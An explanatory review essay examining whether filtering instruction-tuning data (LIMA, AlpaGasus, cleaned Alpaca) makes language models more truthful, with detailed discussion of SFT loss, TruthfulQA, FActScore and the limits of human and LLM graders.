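# Filtering instruction-tuning data for quality, and whether it makes language models more truthful

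## Instruction tuning, data quality and the measurement of truthfulness

Instruction tuning is the training stage that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers first train the model to predict each next word in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text. Given the line "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce three more quiz questions instead of an answer. Developers then train it on thousands of example requests, each with a suitable answer, until it routinely responds to requests. These pairs of requests and answers are the instruction data.

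Developers seldom want to use all the instruction data available, because much of it is badly written, irrelevant or wrong. Since 2023, researchers have built many filters that keep only the better examples, using human experts, a language model that grades each example, or fixed rules. Several survey papers say that a model tuned on filtered data makes fewer false statements than one tuned on unfiltered data. Judging that claim requires knowing how instruction tuning changes a model and what the usual tests of truthfulness measure.

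### What supervised fine-tuning does

The training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the base model to reproduce given answers to given requests. Take the request "Who discovered penicillin, and when?" with the target answer "Alexander Fleming, in 1928." The training software cuts the answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the request and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that went to the token actually standing there. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, add these terms up over each answer and average the sums over the dataset:

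$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\ln P_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \ln P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \ln P_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of examples in it, $x$ a request, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of its answer, and $P_\theta$ the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. Training changes $\theta$ so as to make this number smaller, and it can do so only by raising the probability of the tokens in the target answers.

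Pretraining minimizes the same quantity on far more text, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains. Instruction tuning usually also adds a mask, which leaves the request's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than requests. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics problems in Bangla, gives the masked formula, in which each token's term is multiplied by 1 if the token belongs to the answer and by 0 if it belongs to the prompt.

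Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Suppose the target answer gives the wrong year, "Alexander Fleming, in 1938," and the base model gives 1928 a probability of 0.90 and 1938 a probability of 0.02, treating each year as one token. The loss at that position is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. With the correct year it would have been −ln 0.90, or about 0.1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score behind each probability is $p_k - 1$ for the target token and $p_k$ for every other token. Training therefore raises the score of 1938 in proportion to 0.98 and lowers the score of 1928 in proportion to 0.90. A correct target would have raised the score of 1928 in proportion to only 0.10, because the model already gave the correct year a high probability.

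A single example changes a large model very little, but the same calculation applies to every example in the set. Xie and colleagues describe standard SFT as "treating every token as equally reliable". They survey methods that give doubtful tokens less weight, and they mention filtering as a cruder way to achieve something similar. A filter drops whole examples from $\mathcal{D}$ and leaves the rest at full weight. If it keeps the penicillin answer because the sentence is clear and concise, it also keeps the incorrect date, 1938.

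### Two pools of instruction data

Most filtering research uses a handful of public datasets, and two of them, Alpaca and Dolly, appear often. Rohan Taori and colleagues at Stanford University released Alpaca in March 2023. An OpenAI model wrote all 52,002 of its examples, starting from 175 requests written by people and generating new requests and then the answers to them. No one checked the answers individually. Dolly, which the software company Databricks released a month later, holds about 15,000 examples written by the company's employees. Alpaca was cheap to produce, and it is larger and more uniform in style than Dolly. Either can serve as a pool, the full set from which a filter selects.

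### The claim in the surveys

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known version of the claim about filtering. This survey of hallucination research first appeared in 2023, and the journal *Computational Linguistics* published a revised version in 2025. The survey describes three kinds of hallucination: output that contradicts the user's input, output that contradicts itself, and output that conflicts with established knowledge or cannot be verified against it. The claim about filtering concerns the third kind.

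They argue that carefully chosen answers could counteract some of the falsehoods a model absorbs from its pretraining text. Nobody can check trillions of words by hand, but an instruction dataset has only thousands of examples, so people or programs can go through it. In the survey, they also report looking over some widely used machine-written data, including Alpaca, and finding "a considerable amount of hallucinated answers", though they give no count. A filter therefore has false answers to remove, but it remains open whether filtering for quality removes those answers or only the badly written ones.

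On benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, Zhang and colleagues write, models tuned on curated datasets "outperform those trained on less selective data". They cite four studies of curation, all from 2023:

- Zhou and colleagues' LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that human experts selected and wrote;
- Chen and colleagues' AlpaGasus, which filters Alpaca with a language model as grader;
- Cao, Kang and Sun's *Instruction Mining*, known as InstructMining, which predicts the quality of data from computed scores;
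- a paper by "Lee, Hunter, and Ruiz", which the reference list identifies as *Platypus: Quick, Cheap, and Powerful Refinement of LLMs*.

The passage contains no scores, and its sentence about experimental results cites only the paper introducing TruthfulQA, which tested no filters. "Less selective data" is also ambiguous. It could mean the pool from which the filter selected, or a different dataset with other authors, topics and answer lengths. Only a comparison with the pool isolates the filter, and even then the filtered set is smaller, so size changes along with quality. The evidence has to come from the four studies and their successors.

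Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) make much the same claim in a second survey, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*. They state in an appendix that hand-curated and automatically selected instruction data are "experimentally shown to be effective in reducing hallucination". They cite Zhou, Chen, Cao and Lee, again without figures, and in the same paragraph take their definition of hallucination from Zhang and colleagues. Because the two surveys rely on the same evidence, their agreement does not strengthen the claim.

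Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, still list fine-tuning on curated data as a way to prevent hallucination, citing a rise in truthfulness from 50.18 to 64.14 for Meta's Llama 2. That figure compares the model before and after all of Meta's fine-tuning, which included extensive reinforcement learning from human feedback. It does not compare filtered with unfiltered data.

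Zhang and colleagues also describe a risk that complicates their own claim. Fine-tuning may cause hallucinations when the training answers contain facts the base model never learned, because this trains the model to state things it has no basis for. Even entirely true answers could therefore have this effect. Three properties of a training answer need separate treatment: whether readers prefer it, whether it is true, and whether the base model had learned the facts in it.

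### TruthfulQA

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021, and the filtering literature cites it more often than any other truthfulness benchmark. Lin and colleagues wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories, to bring out "imitative falsehoods", errors that a model is likely to repeat because many people have written them down. One question, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce, asks what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that they pass through your digestive system, while a tempting false one is that watermelons grow in your stomach.

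The benchmark has two multiple-choice scores, and for neither does the model have to write anything. For MC1, as *LoFiT* (2024) describes the procedure, the tester computes how probable the model finds each candidate answer as a continuation of the question. The model earns 1 point if the single true candidate comes out highest and 0 otherwise. MC2 allows several true candidates and measures their share of the total probability:

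$$\text{MC2}(q)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A_{\text{true}}}p(a\mid q)}{\sum_{a\in A_{\text{true}}\cup A_{\text{false}}}p(a\mid q)}$$

Suppose the watermelon question has four candidate answers, and a model's probabilities for them, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.4 for the true answer and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the false ones. The model scores 1 on MC1 and 0.4 on MC2.

MC1 scores from different papers do not always come from the same version of the test. LoFiT describes four or five candidate answers per question. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its model Gopher, describes between 2 and 13, so random guessing would score 22.6%. The Gopher team also listed the candidates in the prompt with letters beside them, so that the model could compare them.

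In the free-answer version, the model writes a sentence or two, and a grader marks the answer separately for truthfulness and informativeness. Human graders choose among thirteen labels and check the answer against a reliable source. Most researchers use a cheaper method, in which two GPT-3 models fine-tuned by the benchmark's creators grade the answers, GPT-judge for truthfulness and GPT-info for informativeness. Zhang and colleagues put GPT-judge's agreement with human graders at 90 to 96%, which is good enough for a rough ranking but less reliable when two models differ by three points. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes another automatic score, the answer's similarity to the nearest true reference answer minus its similarity to the nearest false one.

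The second mark, informativeness, measures how much useful content an answer gives, whether or not that content is true. It is needed because an answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truthfulness but be useless. A truthfulness score alone can rise simply because the model has become terse or evasive, which a change of training data can easily cause.

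The multiple-choice versions have a worse problem, because a program can do well on them without reading the questions. In the original version, the answer options contain clues to which one is correct. For example, false options often paraphrase one another, so the option that differs is likely to be true. *Truth Neurons* (2025) cites a result by Turner and Kurzeja that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. In response, the benchmark's developers released a revision in 2025 that pairs one true answer with one false answer. The four studies in the survey date from 2023, so any multiple-choice scores in them come from the old version.

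The revision is better, but surface features of its answers still help identify the true ones. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, computed six such features for each answer in its 790 pairs, including length, number of hedging words and number of negations. A logistic regression on those features told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Namjoo and colleagues urge some caution about the negation result, since in a test of popular misconceptions the truth is often "no". They also cite work by Chandak and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small language model on the answer options alone and reached 83%. As a remedy, Namjoo and colleagues offer a subset of 476 pairs on which the six features are nearly useless for telling true answers from false ones.

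Filtering instruction data changes the style of the answers a model learns from, often including their length and caution. If the tuned model comes to favor careful, negative phrasing, its multiple-choice score can rise even if its knowledge of the facts has not changed. A gain of a few points on MC1 or MC2 is therefore weak evidence of greater truthfulness unless a free-answer test also shows a gain. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers still do not know how well a model's ability to pick out true statements predicts the truthfulness of what it writes.

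### Counting atomic claims

TruthfulQA covers one kind of error, the popular misconception. It is little use for detecting whether a model invents details of an obscure person's life, so researchers test for that by splitting long answers into claims and checking each one. The standard example is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. They ask a model for biographies and split each one into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that can be checked separately. A person or a program checks each claim against a reference source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of supported claims in each biography, averaged over all the biographies. In the automatic version, one program retrieves relevant passages and a language model decides whether they support the claim.

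Suppose a model is asked about a fictional botanist, Marta Elling, and writes, "Marta Elling (1901–1978) was a Norwegian botanist. She studied in Oslo, catalogued the mosses of Svalbard and won the Linden Medal in 1952." The reference source is a fictional encyclopedia.

| Atomic claim | What the encyclopedia has | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Elling was born in 1901 | born 1901 | yes |
| Elling died in 1978 | died 1987 | no |
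| Elling was Norwegian | Norwegian | yes |
| Elling was a botanist | botanist | yes |
| Elling studied in Oslo | degree from Oslo | yes |
| Elling catalogued the mosses of Svalbard | author of a Svalbard moss catalogue | yes |
| Elling won the Linden Medal | no mention | no |
| Elling won it in 1952 | no mention | no |

The encyclopedia supports five of the eight claims, so the biography scores 5/8, or 62.5%. The two claims about the medal count as unsupported even though the encyclopedia does not contradict them; perhaps Elling won it and the encyclopedia left it out. The measure also gives a wrong date of death the same weight as a wrong profession.

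Now let a second model write only "Marta Elling was a Norwegian botanist." That makes two claims, both with support, and a score of 100%. FActScore measures precision, and saying less is the easiest way to improve it. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in 2024 with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for long factual answers on many topics, and SAFE, a program that checks each claim through Google searches. Their score, F1@K, combines precision $P$ with a form of recall, $R_K = \min(S/K, 1)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ the number a reader would want:

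$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

With $K = 8$, the long biography has $P = R_K = 0.625$ and scores 0.625. The short one has $P = 1$ but $R_K = 0.25$, and scores 0.4. The order of the two models has reversed, and only the weight given to information has changed.

WildHallucinations, also from 2024, applies the same claim-by-claim method to people, places and things that users mentioned in real conversations with chatbots. About half of these have no Wikipedia page, so the checker uses web pages instead. Less-documented subjects make the test harder, because models tend to know less about them. All the automatic checkers make mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues warn that reliability varies with the topic and the model that wrote the text.

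### Scores that measure something else

Research on instruction data reports other measures, such as win rates, more often than any of these. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a human or machine judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Most judges would probably choose the longer biography of Marta Elling, because it looks complete and they wouldn't notice the wrong date unless they looked it up. Zhang and colleagues observe that a hallucinated statement can be plausible enough to get past human readers, and that training on human preferences can teach a model to favor agreeing with the user over being accurate. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Gudibande and colleagues in which weaker models, trained on a stronger model's answers, picked up its style but not its abilities. Judges who respond to style will rate such models as improved.

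A helpfulness grade has another form of the same weakness. The grader scores a single answer, perhaps from 1 to 5, on how well it serves the person who asked. The score combines accuracy with relevance, completeness and tone, so the contribution of accuracy cannot be separated out. It also reflects accuracy only as far as the grader can recognize errors. Many filters use this kind of grade to choose training examples, in which case it describes the data, not the tuned model.

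MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, comes closer to measuring truthfulness because its answers are right or wrong. It tests whether a model can pick the right one of four options. A wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so the exam rewards guessing, and random guessing earns about 25%. Truthfulness in ordinary use depends on what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Two models that each know the answers to 60% of the questions may get the same MMLU score. But if they are asked the remaining questions in conversation, and one always makes up an answer while the other admits that it doesn't know, the second is much more truthful.

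## Selection by human experts: comparisons between hand-curated and other datasets

The most direct way to filter instruction data is to have knowledgeable people read it and keep the good examples. This is slow, but a person can look up a doubtful date, while a length limit or spelling rule can't. The best-known example is LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"). Both 2023 surveys cite it for the claim that curated data makes models more truthful.

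### What LIMA contains

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) assembled 1,000 examples from six sources and used them to tune LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta.

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens | How the team got the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology sites | 200 | 523 | user votes, then automatic rules |
| Stack Exchange, other sites | 200 | 530 | user votes, then automatic rules |
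| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | sampling from 19 categories of articles |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 | by hand, from the most popular posts |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | one random example from each of 50 tasks |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 | wrote them for the dataset |

Zhou and colleagues say in their introduction that they wrote 250 examples themselves. Fifty of those come from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of some 1,600 language tasks such as summarizing and paraphrasing, and the team did no more than lightly edit some of them.

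Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites whose users vote answers up or down. The team took the highest-scoring questions on each site and kept the top answer to each if its score was at least 10. A program then removed answers shorter than 1,200 or longer than 4,096 characters, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. It also removed links and images.

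The votes probably reflect accuracy to some extent. Programmers test the code in answers and vote accordingly, although on a cooking or travel site a popular error may get as many votes as a correct answer. The other rules concern form. For example, "Alexander Fleming, in 1928" correctly answers the penicillin question but would be rejected because it is more than a thousand characters below the minimum length.

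Experts chose little of the LIMA dataset by hand, despite its reputation for expert curation. The team used votes, rules and sampling to select the 600 examples from Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The 150 examples it picked by hand are poems and stories, which are not true or false in the ordinary sense. The researchers wrote another 200 answers themselves. They describe aiming for a uniform, helpful tone in these, but they do not describe checking any answer against a source. They do mention reliability when explaining why they used questions from one Reddit forum only for testing, saying that its top answers "are not necessarily reliable". Zhang and colleagues nonetheless describe LIMA as the work of experts who annotated it "to ensure correctness and diversity".

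### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues kept the dataset small to test what they call the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, tuning gets the model to answer a question instead of following it with more questions, as in a quiz, and a thousand examples might well be enough for that.

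If tuning adds almost no knowledge, as the hypothesis holds, good answers cannot teach a model what it did not learn in pretraining, and a few wrong answers should do little damage to its existing knowledge. Removing false answers from the training data would then bring little benefit. Tuning could still affect truthfulness by teaching the model which format to use. A base model pretrained on both the myth about watermelon seeds and its correction can produce either, and training on answers written like a careful reference work may make the correction more likely. The same training could make the model less truthful if it teaches it to write 500 words on subjects about which it has very little knowledge.

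Zhou and colleagues' evidence mostly concerns formats. LIMA's training examples include no multi-turn conversations, and in ten test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. When the team tuned a new version with 30 conversations added, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a model much about the world, so the ability to hold a conversation must have been largely there already. But the team did not measure which facts the model knew before and after tuning, so these results do not test the part of the hypothesis about knowledge.

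### Preferences and helpfulness grades

To evaluate LIMA, the team collected 300 prompts, 230 of their own and 70 from Reddit, and showed crowd workers LIMA's answer to each one beside another model's. The workers were asked to imagine that they needed help with the question and to pick the better answer, or neither. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4, all as of April 2023. We can learn little about the effect of training data from these comparisons, because the companies' models also had different base models and, in most cases, additional training with reinforcement learning.

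The comparison with Alpaca is more informative, because Zhou and colleagues tuned the same LLaMA 65B model on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers to the Alpaca model's, and using GPT-4 as the judge gave much the same result. The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers. They rated half excellent and judged that six failed to do what the prompt required.

Some of the sample outputs that Zhou and colleagues print contain false statements for which this evaluation had no category. When a user wants to quiet a neighbor's dog, LIMA replies that it has used Benadryl on dogs before. Zhou and colleagues rightly present the reply as a safety failure, but it is also false, because a language model cannot have given a dog medication. In an imaginary eyewitness account of the Apollo 11 landing, LIMA has Buzz Aldrin step onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong, although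 the user had not asked for a different history and LIMA had put Armstrong first earlier in the same conversation.

An experiment on the smaller LLaMA 7B comes much closer to isolating the effect of a filter, because it compares datasets of the same size from the same source. The team tuned one copy on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed the filters and a second copy, the size-matched random baseline, on 2,000 answers sampled at random without any filter. ChatGPT graded five answers from each model to every test prompt for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6, and the model tuned on filtered data scored about 0.5 points higher.

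That half point is hard to read as a gain in accuracy. The grading instructions, which Zhou and colleagues reproduce in an appendix, describe the six grades in terms of relevance, clarity, completeness, detail and organization, but never mention whether the answer is correct. The top grade calls for headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and a 4 requires detail that a 3 may lack. Because the filter had removed every training answer under 1,200 characters, the model trained on the filtered data could have gained half a point just by writing longer answers.

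Training on up to 16 times as much filtered data did not raise the helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave. As LIMA's training went on, its grades rose even though it got worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it had not seen, so the team chose by hand when to stop.

None of these experiments measures truthfulness, and neither does anything in the appendices, which cover sample training data, the prediction result, the instructions to human and machine graders, and some tests of formatting. LIMA shows that people like the answers of a model tuned on a small, hand-curated dataset, but it does not support the claim about truthfulness for which the surveys cite it.

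### Cleaning Alpaca by hand

People can also repair a pool that already exists. In the AlpacaDataCleaned project, which Gene Ruebsamen and other volunteers began in 2023, contributors correct or remove faulty Alpaca examples, partly by hand and partly by rule. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, list ten kinds of fault that the project addresses:

- hallucinations and wrong answers;
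- empty outputs, empty code examples and outputs that read "N/A";
- merged instructions, nonsensical instructions and instructions to generate images;
- inconsistent input fields and stray control characters.

Only the first item on that list concerns truth, and it is hard to establish how much of the cleaning falls under it. Zhang and colleagues' inspection of Alpaca helps little here, since they call it preliminary and do not explain how they checked the answers.

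In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) took 300 Alpaca examples that do not occur in the cleaned version and paired each with the most similar example that does. Three of the researchers compared the examples in each pair without knowing which was which. They counted one of the 300 as faulty only if all three agreed, after discussion, that its counterpart was clearly better, and they found 146 faulty examples.

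| Kind of fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| Noise, such as "No input required" in the field for input | 77 |
| Need for images, web pages or other things a text-only model cannot use | 29 |
| Factual errors, bad arithmetic or answers that go out of date | 14 |
| Output that is missing, ungrammatical or not what the instruction asked for | 13 |
| Too little information to carry out the task | 13 |

More than half the faults were clutter, and about one in ten concerned facts or arithmetic. For example, one Alpaca answer gives the average of 10, 12 and 15 as 12.67 instead of 12.33. Most of the effort in a thorough cleaning of Alpaca would therefore go into fixing problems unrelated to truth.

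The real share of false answers may be higher than these counts suggest. Under the guidelines, annotators were to call two examples equal when in doubt, and they did not have to look anything up. Weber-Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no separate category for hallucination, and some of it evidently falls into other categories. For example, they classify an Alpaca answer that summarizes a *New York Times* article from its web address alone as a task that requires web browsing. The sample also comes from examples that the volunteers had already changed or dropped, so it does not give an error rate for Alpaca as a whole.

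Huerta-Enochian and Ko tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on the original and cleaned versions of Alpaca and ran TruthfulQA on them, but they did this to study a training setting, not the cleaning. By then the cleaned version also included material from GPT-4, a stronger model than the one that wrote the original answers. Answers in the cleaned version averaged 163 tokens, against 65 in the original. Any difference in truthfulness between the two sets of models could therefore come from the cleaning, the GPT-4 material or the longer answers.

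*Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) offers more direct evidence, because it scores tuned models for factual accuracy. The models answer questions about products using retrieved passages. One version of Meta's Llama-3 was tuned on answers cleaned by people, and another on answers cleaned automatically. Human evaluators found hallucinations in 14% of answers from the first version, 13% from the second and 13% from Llama-3 without the extra tuning. On the automatic factuality score, the second version did slightly better than the first, and neither was significantly better than the original Llama-3. The human evaluation includes no model tuned on the uncleaned answers, so it cannot show how much the cleaning helped. The results do give some reason to doubt that human cleaning is worth its price, at least for this narrow task, in which the model is given the facts.

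### How often people notice a false statement

Expert selection improves truthfulness only if the experts notice what is false. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well crowd workers do this. The workers read summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, and marked which kinds of errors each one contained. The researchers told them to check for factual errors using Wikipedia or Google. As an attention check, the researchers also included answers to the wrong question, which the workers rated lower more than 97% of the time.

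These attentive workers agreed least about whether an answer contained a factual error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.64 on factual errors, compared with 0.94 on whether the model had refused to answer. They also rated off-topic answers as less factual, even though an off-topic answer can be accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a poor first impression affects every later judgment.

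Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. They also told the models to write in either a cautious or an authoritative tone, and hid that instruction from the workers. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers | Researchers |
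|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

When the models were given no instruction about tone, the workers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did. When the models wrote in an authoritative tone, the researchers found more errors and the workers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own judgments are not strictly unbiased, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The gap is still very large, and a filter that depends on a quick human reading is most likely to miss false answers that sound confident.

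The findings are also relevant to preference studies such as LIMA's. A separate group of workers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. A factual error lowered that score much less than a refusal did, and answers that sounded more assertive tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). LIMA's crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time, counting half a point when one of them called a tie. That is fairly high agreement about which answer is better, but two workers can agree while both overlook the same factual error.

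Experts who take their time do better, as the right-hand column of the table suggests, but they still make mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used only expert annotators to check another dataset, and report that the annotators "sometimes missed crucial details" and changed their verdicts in discussion. Three experts can discuss 300 pairs of examples but not all 52,000 in Alpaca, so large projects rely on rules, votes or less careful readers.

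It is also unsafe to assume that text is accurate because a person wrote it. Hosking and colleagues included human-written reference texts among the answers in their first experiment, and the workers marked factual errors in 8.3% of them, more than for any of the four models. Because the marks are so unreliable, this is weak evidence that the human texts were worse, but it gives no support for assuming that human-written text is accurate.

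### What a comparison of two datasets can show

If the LIMA and Alpaca models scored differently on FActScore, the claim-by-claim test of biographies, the difference would be hard to interpret because their datasets differ in many ways. Alpaca has 52 times as many examples but only about six times as much text. Its answers average 65 tokens, while LIMA's average about 685, based on the figures for the six sources. People wrote LIMA's answers, and a language model wrote Alpaca's. LIMA also leans toward programming, science, hobbies and fiction.

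Answer length alone could determine which model scores higher, since FActScore favors short answers and F1@K favors fuller ones. On FActScore, the model trained on LIMA could score below the one trained on Alpaca even if every answer in LIMA were correct and many in Alpaca were false.

The format of training examples can also change a truthfulness score. Huerta-Enochian and Ko made a third dataset from the cleaned Alpaca by reversing its longer examples, so that the model received the answer and had to predict the question. The facts in the text stayed the same. When training gave a suitable weight to predicting the prompt as well as the reply, models tuned on the reversed examples scored higher on the free-answer form of TruthfulQA than models tuned on either ordinary version. The effects were small. On tests of this type, the choice of weight changed scores by less than two percentage points,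 and the researchers used a single random seed. But papers on data quality often report differences of only a few points.

When Zhou and colleagues compare Stack Exchange with wikiHow to study the variety of prompts, they note that the two sources may differ in other respects too. This problem is greater for LIMA and Alpaca. Comparing those two shows that a dataset of 1,000 examples can produce a better-liked model than one of 52,000, which was a useful discovery in 2023, when many developers were competing on size. Isolating the effect of quality on truthfulness would take something more like the experiment on the 7B model, with one source and equal numbers of examples. It would also need answers of similar length and a test of whether the tuned model's claims are true.

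Even a perfect fact-checker would not know which facts the base model had learned. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem for training answers that admit ignorance, which reflect gaps in the annotator's knowledge rather than the model's. It also applies to choosing answers that state facts. One question in LIMA's training data is whether the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, was mass-produced, and the answer includes the ship's serial number. A devoted fan could confirm the number but not whether LLaMA had learned it. If it had not, the example trains the model to supply serial numbers without having learned them. Researchers later found that adding LIMA to the training data lowered a model's factual precision.

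## Selection by LLM judges: filtering one pool and retraining the same model

Alpaca has 52,002 examples, too many for experts to read carefully, but a language model can grade every one. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Researchers usually tune the same base model twice, once on the examples that pass and once on the whole pool. This avoids most of the problems in comparing LIMA with Alpaca. The two training sets still differ in size, which researchers can control for by also tuning the base model on a random subset as large as the filtered one.

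### How AlpaGasus grades and filters

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which the surveys cite as their example of this method, sent each Alpaca example to ChatGPT in a fixed prompt. The prompt contained the instruction, any accompanying input and the response, and asked ChatGPT to rate the response for "accuracy" from 0 to 5. ChatGPT had to put the score on the first line and an explanation below it. Because a language model writes from left to right, the explanation could not affect the score.

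The filter keeps every example whose score reaches a threshold:

$$S=\{x\in V : G(x)\ge\tau\}$$

Here $V$ is the pool, $G(x)$ is the score that ChatGPT gave example $x$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 4.5 after looking at the distribution of scores, and 9,229 of the 52,002 examples (about 18%) passed. The prompt did not define accuracy. It also included no reference answer, and ChatGPT had no search engine, so it could judge factual claims only from what it had learned in training.

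One of the rejected examples has the instruction "Classify the item as either animal or vegetable" and the input "Banana". The response is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT gave it 2.0, well below the 4.5 cutoff, so the filter dropped it. In its explanation, ChatGPT accepted that a banana counts as a vegetable here but wrote that the response had classified it as an animal. Few developers would want to keep such a clumsy example, but ChatGPT's stated reason for the low score was wrong, because the response rejects "animal" and gives the answer that ChatGPT itself considered correct.

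Other low scores are easier to defend. An example that paired an instruction to design a company logo with only a "no output" marker also got 2.0. Another paired an instruction to design a poster with the response "No output required". It got 2.5, which ChatGPT explained as the midpoint between a completely inaccurate and a completely accurate answer. Removing these examples makes sense, though a simple text search would find them too.

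### Accuracy scores that depend on detail

Most of the removed examples scored much higher than these. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 4.0, about 39,000 examples passed. ChatGPT scored in half-point steps, so roughly 30,000 examples, or about 70% of those that the stricter threshold removed, must have scored exactly 4.0.

Chen and colleagues print two Alpaca examples with this score, one comparing commercial banks with investment banks and the other describing the uses of statistics in economics. ChatGPT identified no false statements in either and described both as broadly accurate, but criticized them for lacking detail or specific examples.

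The same thing happened when the team applied the filter to the human-written Dolly dataset. One Dolly answer correctly defines a bicameral legislature as "A legislative body comprised of two separate chambers". ChatGPT called it accurate but gave it 4.0 because it could have included more information. Another instruction asks for at least seven crops grown in California. The response lists seven, and ChatGPT gave it 4.0 because California grows other crops too. Short answers do not always lose points, though. ChatGPT gave 5.0 to the answer "George Washington" for a question about the first American president.

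The filter also kept answers that contained false statements. One Dolly answer, which scored 4.5, suggests a day's sightseeing in New Delhi and describes the 240-foot Qutb Minar as "considered the tallest minaret in the world". The minaret of the Hassan II Mosque in Casablanca, completed in 1993, is almost three times as tall. ChatGPT's review described the itinerary as accurate and suggested only adding details, such as opening times. The filter therefore kept this answer but rejected the correct definition of a bicameral legislature. A few printed examples are not enough to estimate an error rate, but they show that a high "accuracy" score may mean that an answer is long and informative.

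Chen and colleagues also replaced the word "accuracy" in the prompt with "helpfulness". A model trained on about 2,000 examples selected this way beat the full-data model on three of four test sets, which leaves some doubt about how much the request for accuracy contributed to the main result.

### AlpaGasus against the full pool and a random subset

Chen and colleagues tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 9,229 selected examples, using Alpaca's original training settings. They compared these models with ones tuned on all of Alpaca, using 730 prompts from four public test sets. GPT-4 scored the two answers to each prompt side by side, each from 1 to 10. LLM judges tend to favor an answer because of the position it appears in, so the team ran every comparison in both orders. AlpaGasus counted as the winner only if it won both times, or won once and drew once.

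AlpaGasus beat the full-data model on all four test sets at both model sizes. It also beat a model tuned on about 9,000 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, so selecting examples by ChatGPT's scores led to better-liked answers than selecting them at random.

Three people also compared the two 13B models on 160 of the prompts. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times. The participants were asked to consider relevance, completeness, coherence and accuracy, but they gave only one overall verdict on each pair of answers, so it is unclear how much accuracy contributed to their preference for AlpaGasus.

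GPT-4's ratings have the same limitation. Like the helpfulness grades in the LIMA study, they may also favor longer answers. The team asked GPT-4 to consider the level of detail, among other things, and ChatGPT had already given lower scores to training answers that lacked detail.

Scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU depend less on style.

| Model and pool | Filtered data | Random data, same size | Full pool |
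|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, Alpaca | 38.78 | 36.93 | 40.86 |
| LLaMA 13B, Alpaca | 46.12 | 44.98 | 47.89 |
| LLaMA 7B, Dolly | 35.83 | 35.01 | 36.25 |
| LLaMA 13B, Dolly | 46.92 | 44.39 | 46.13 |

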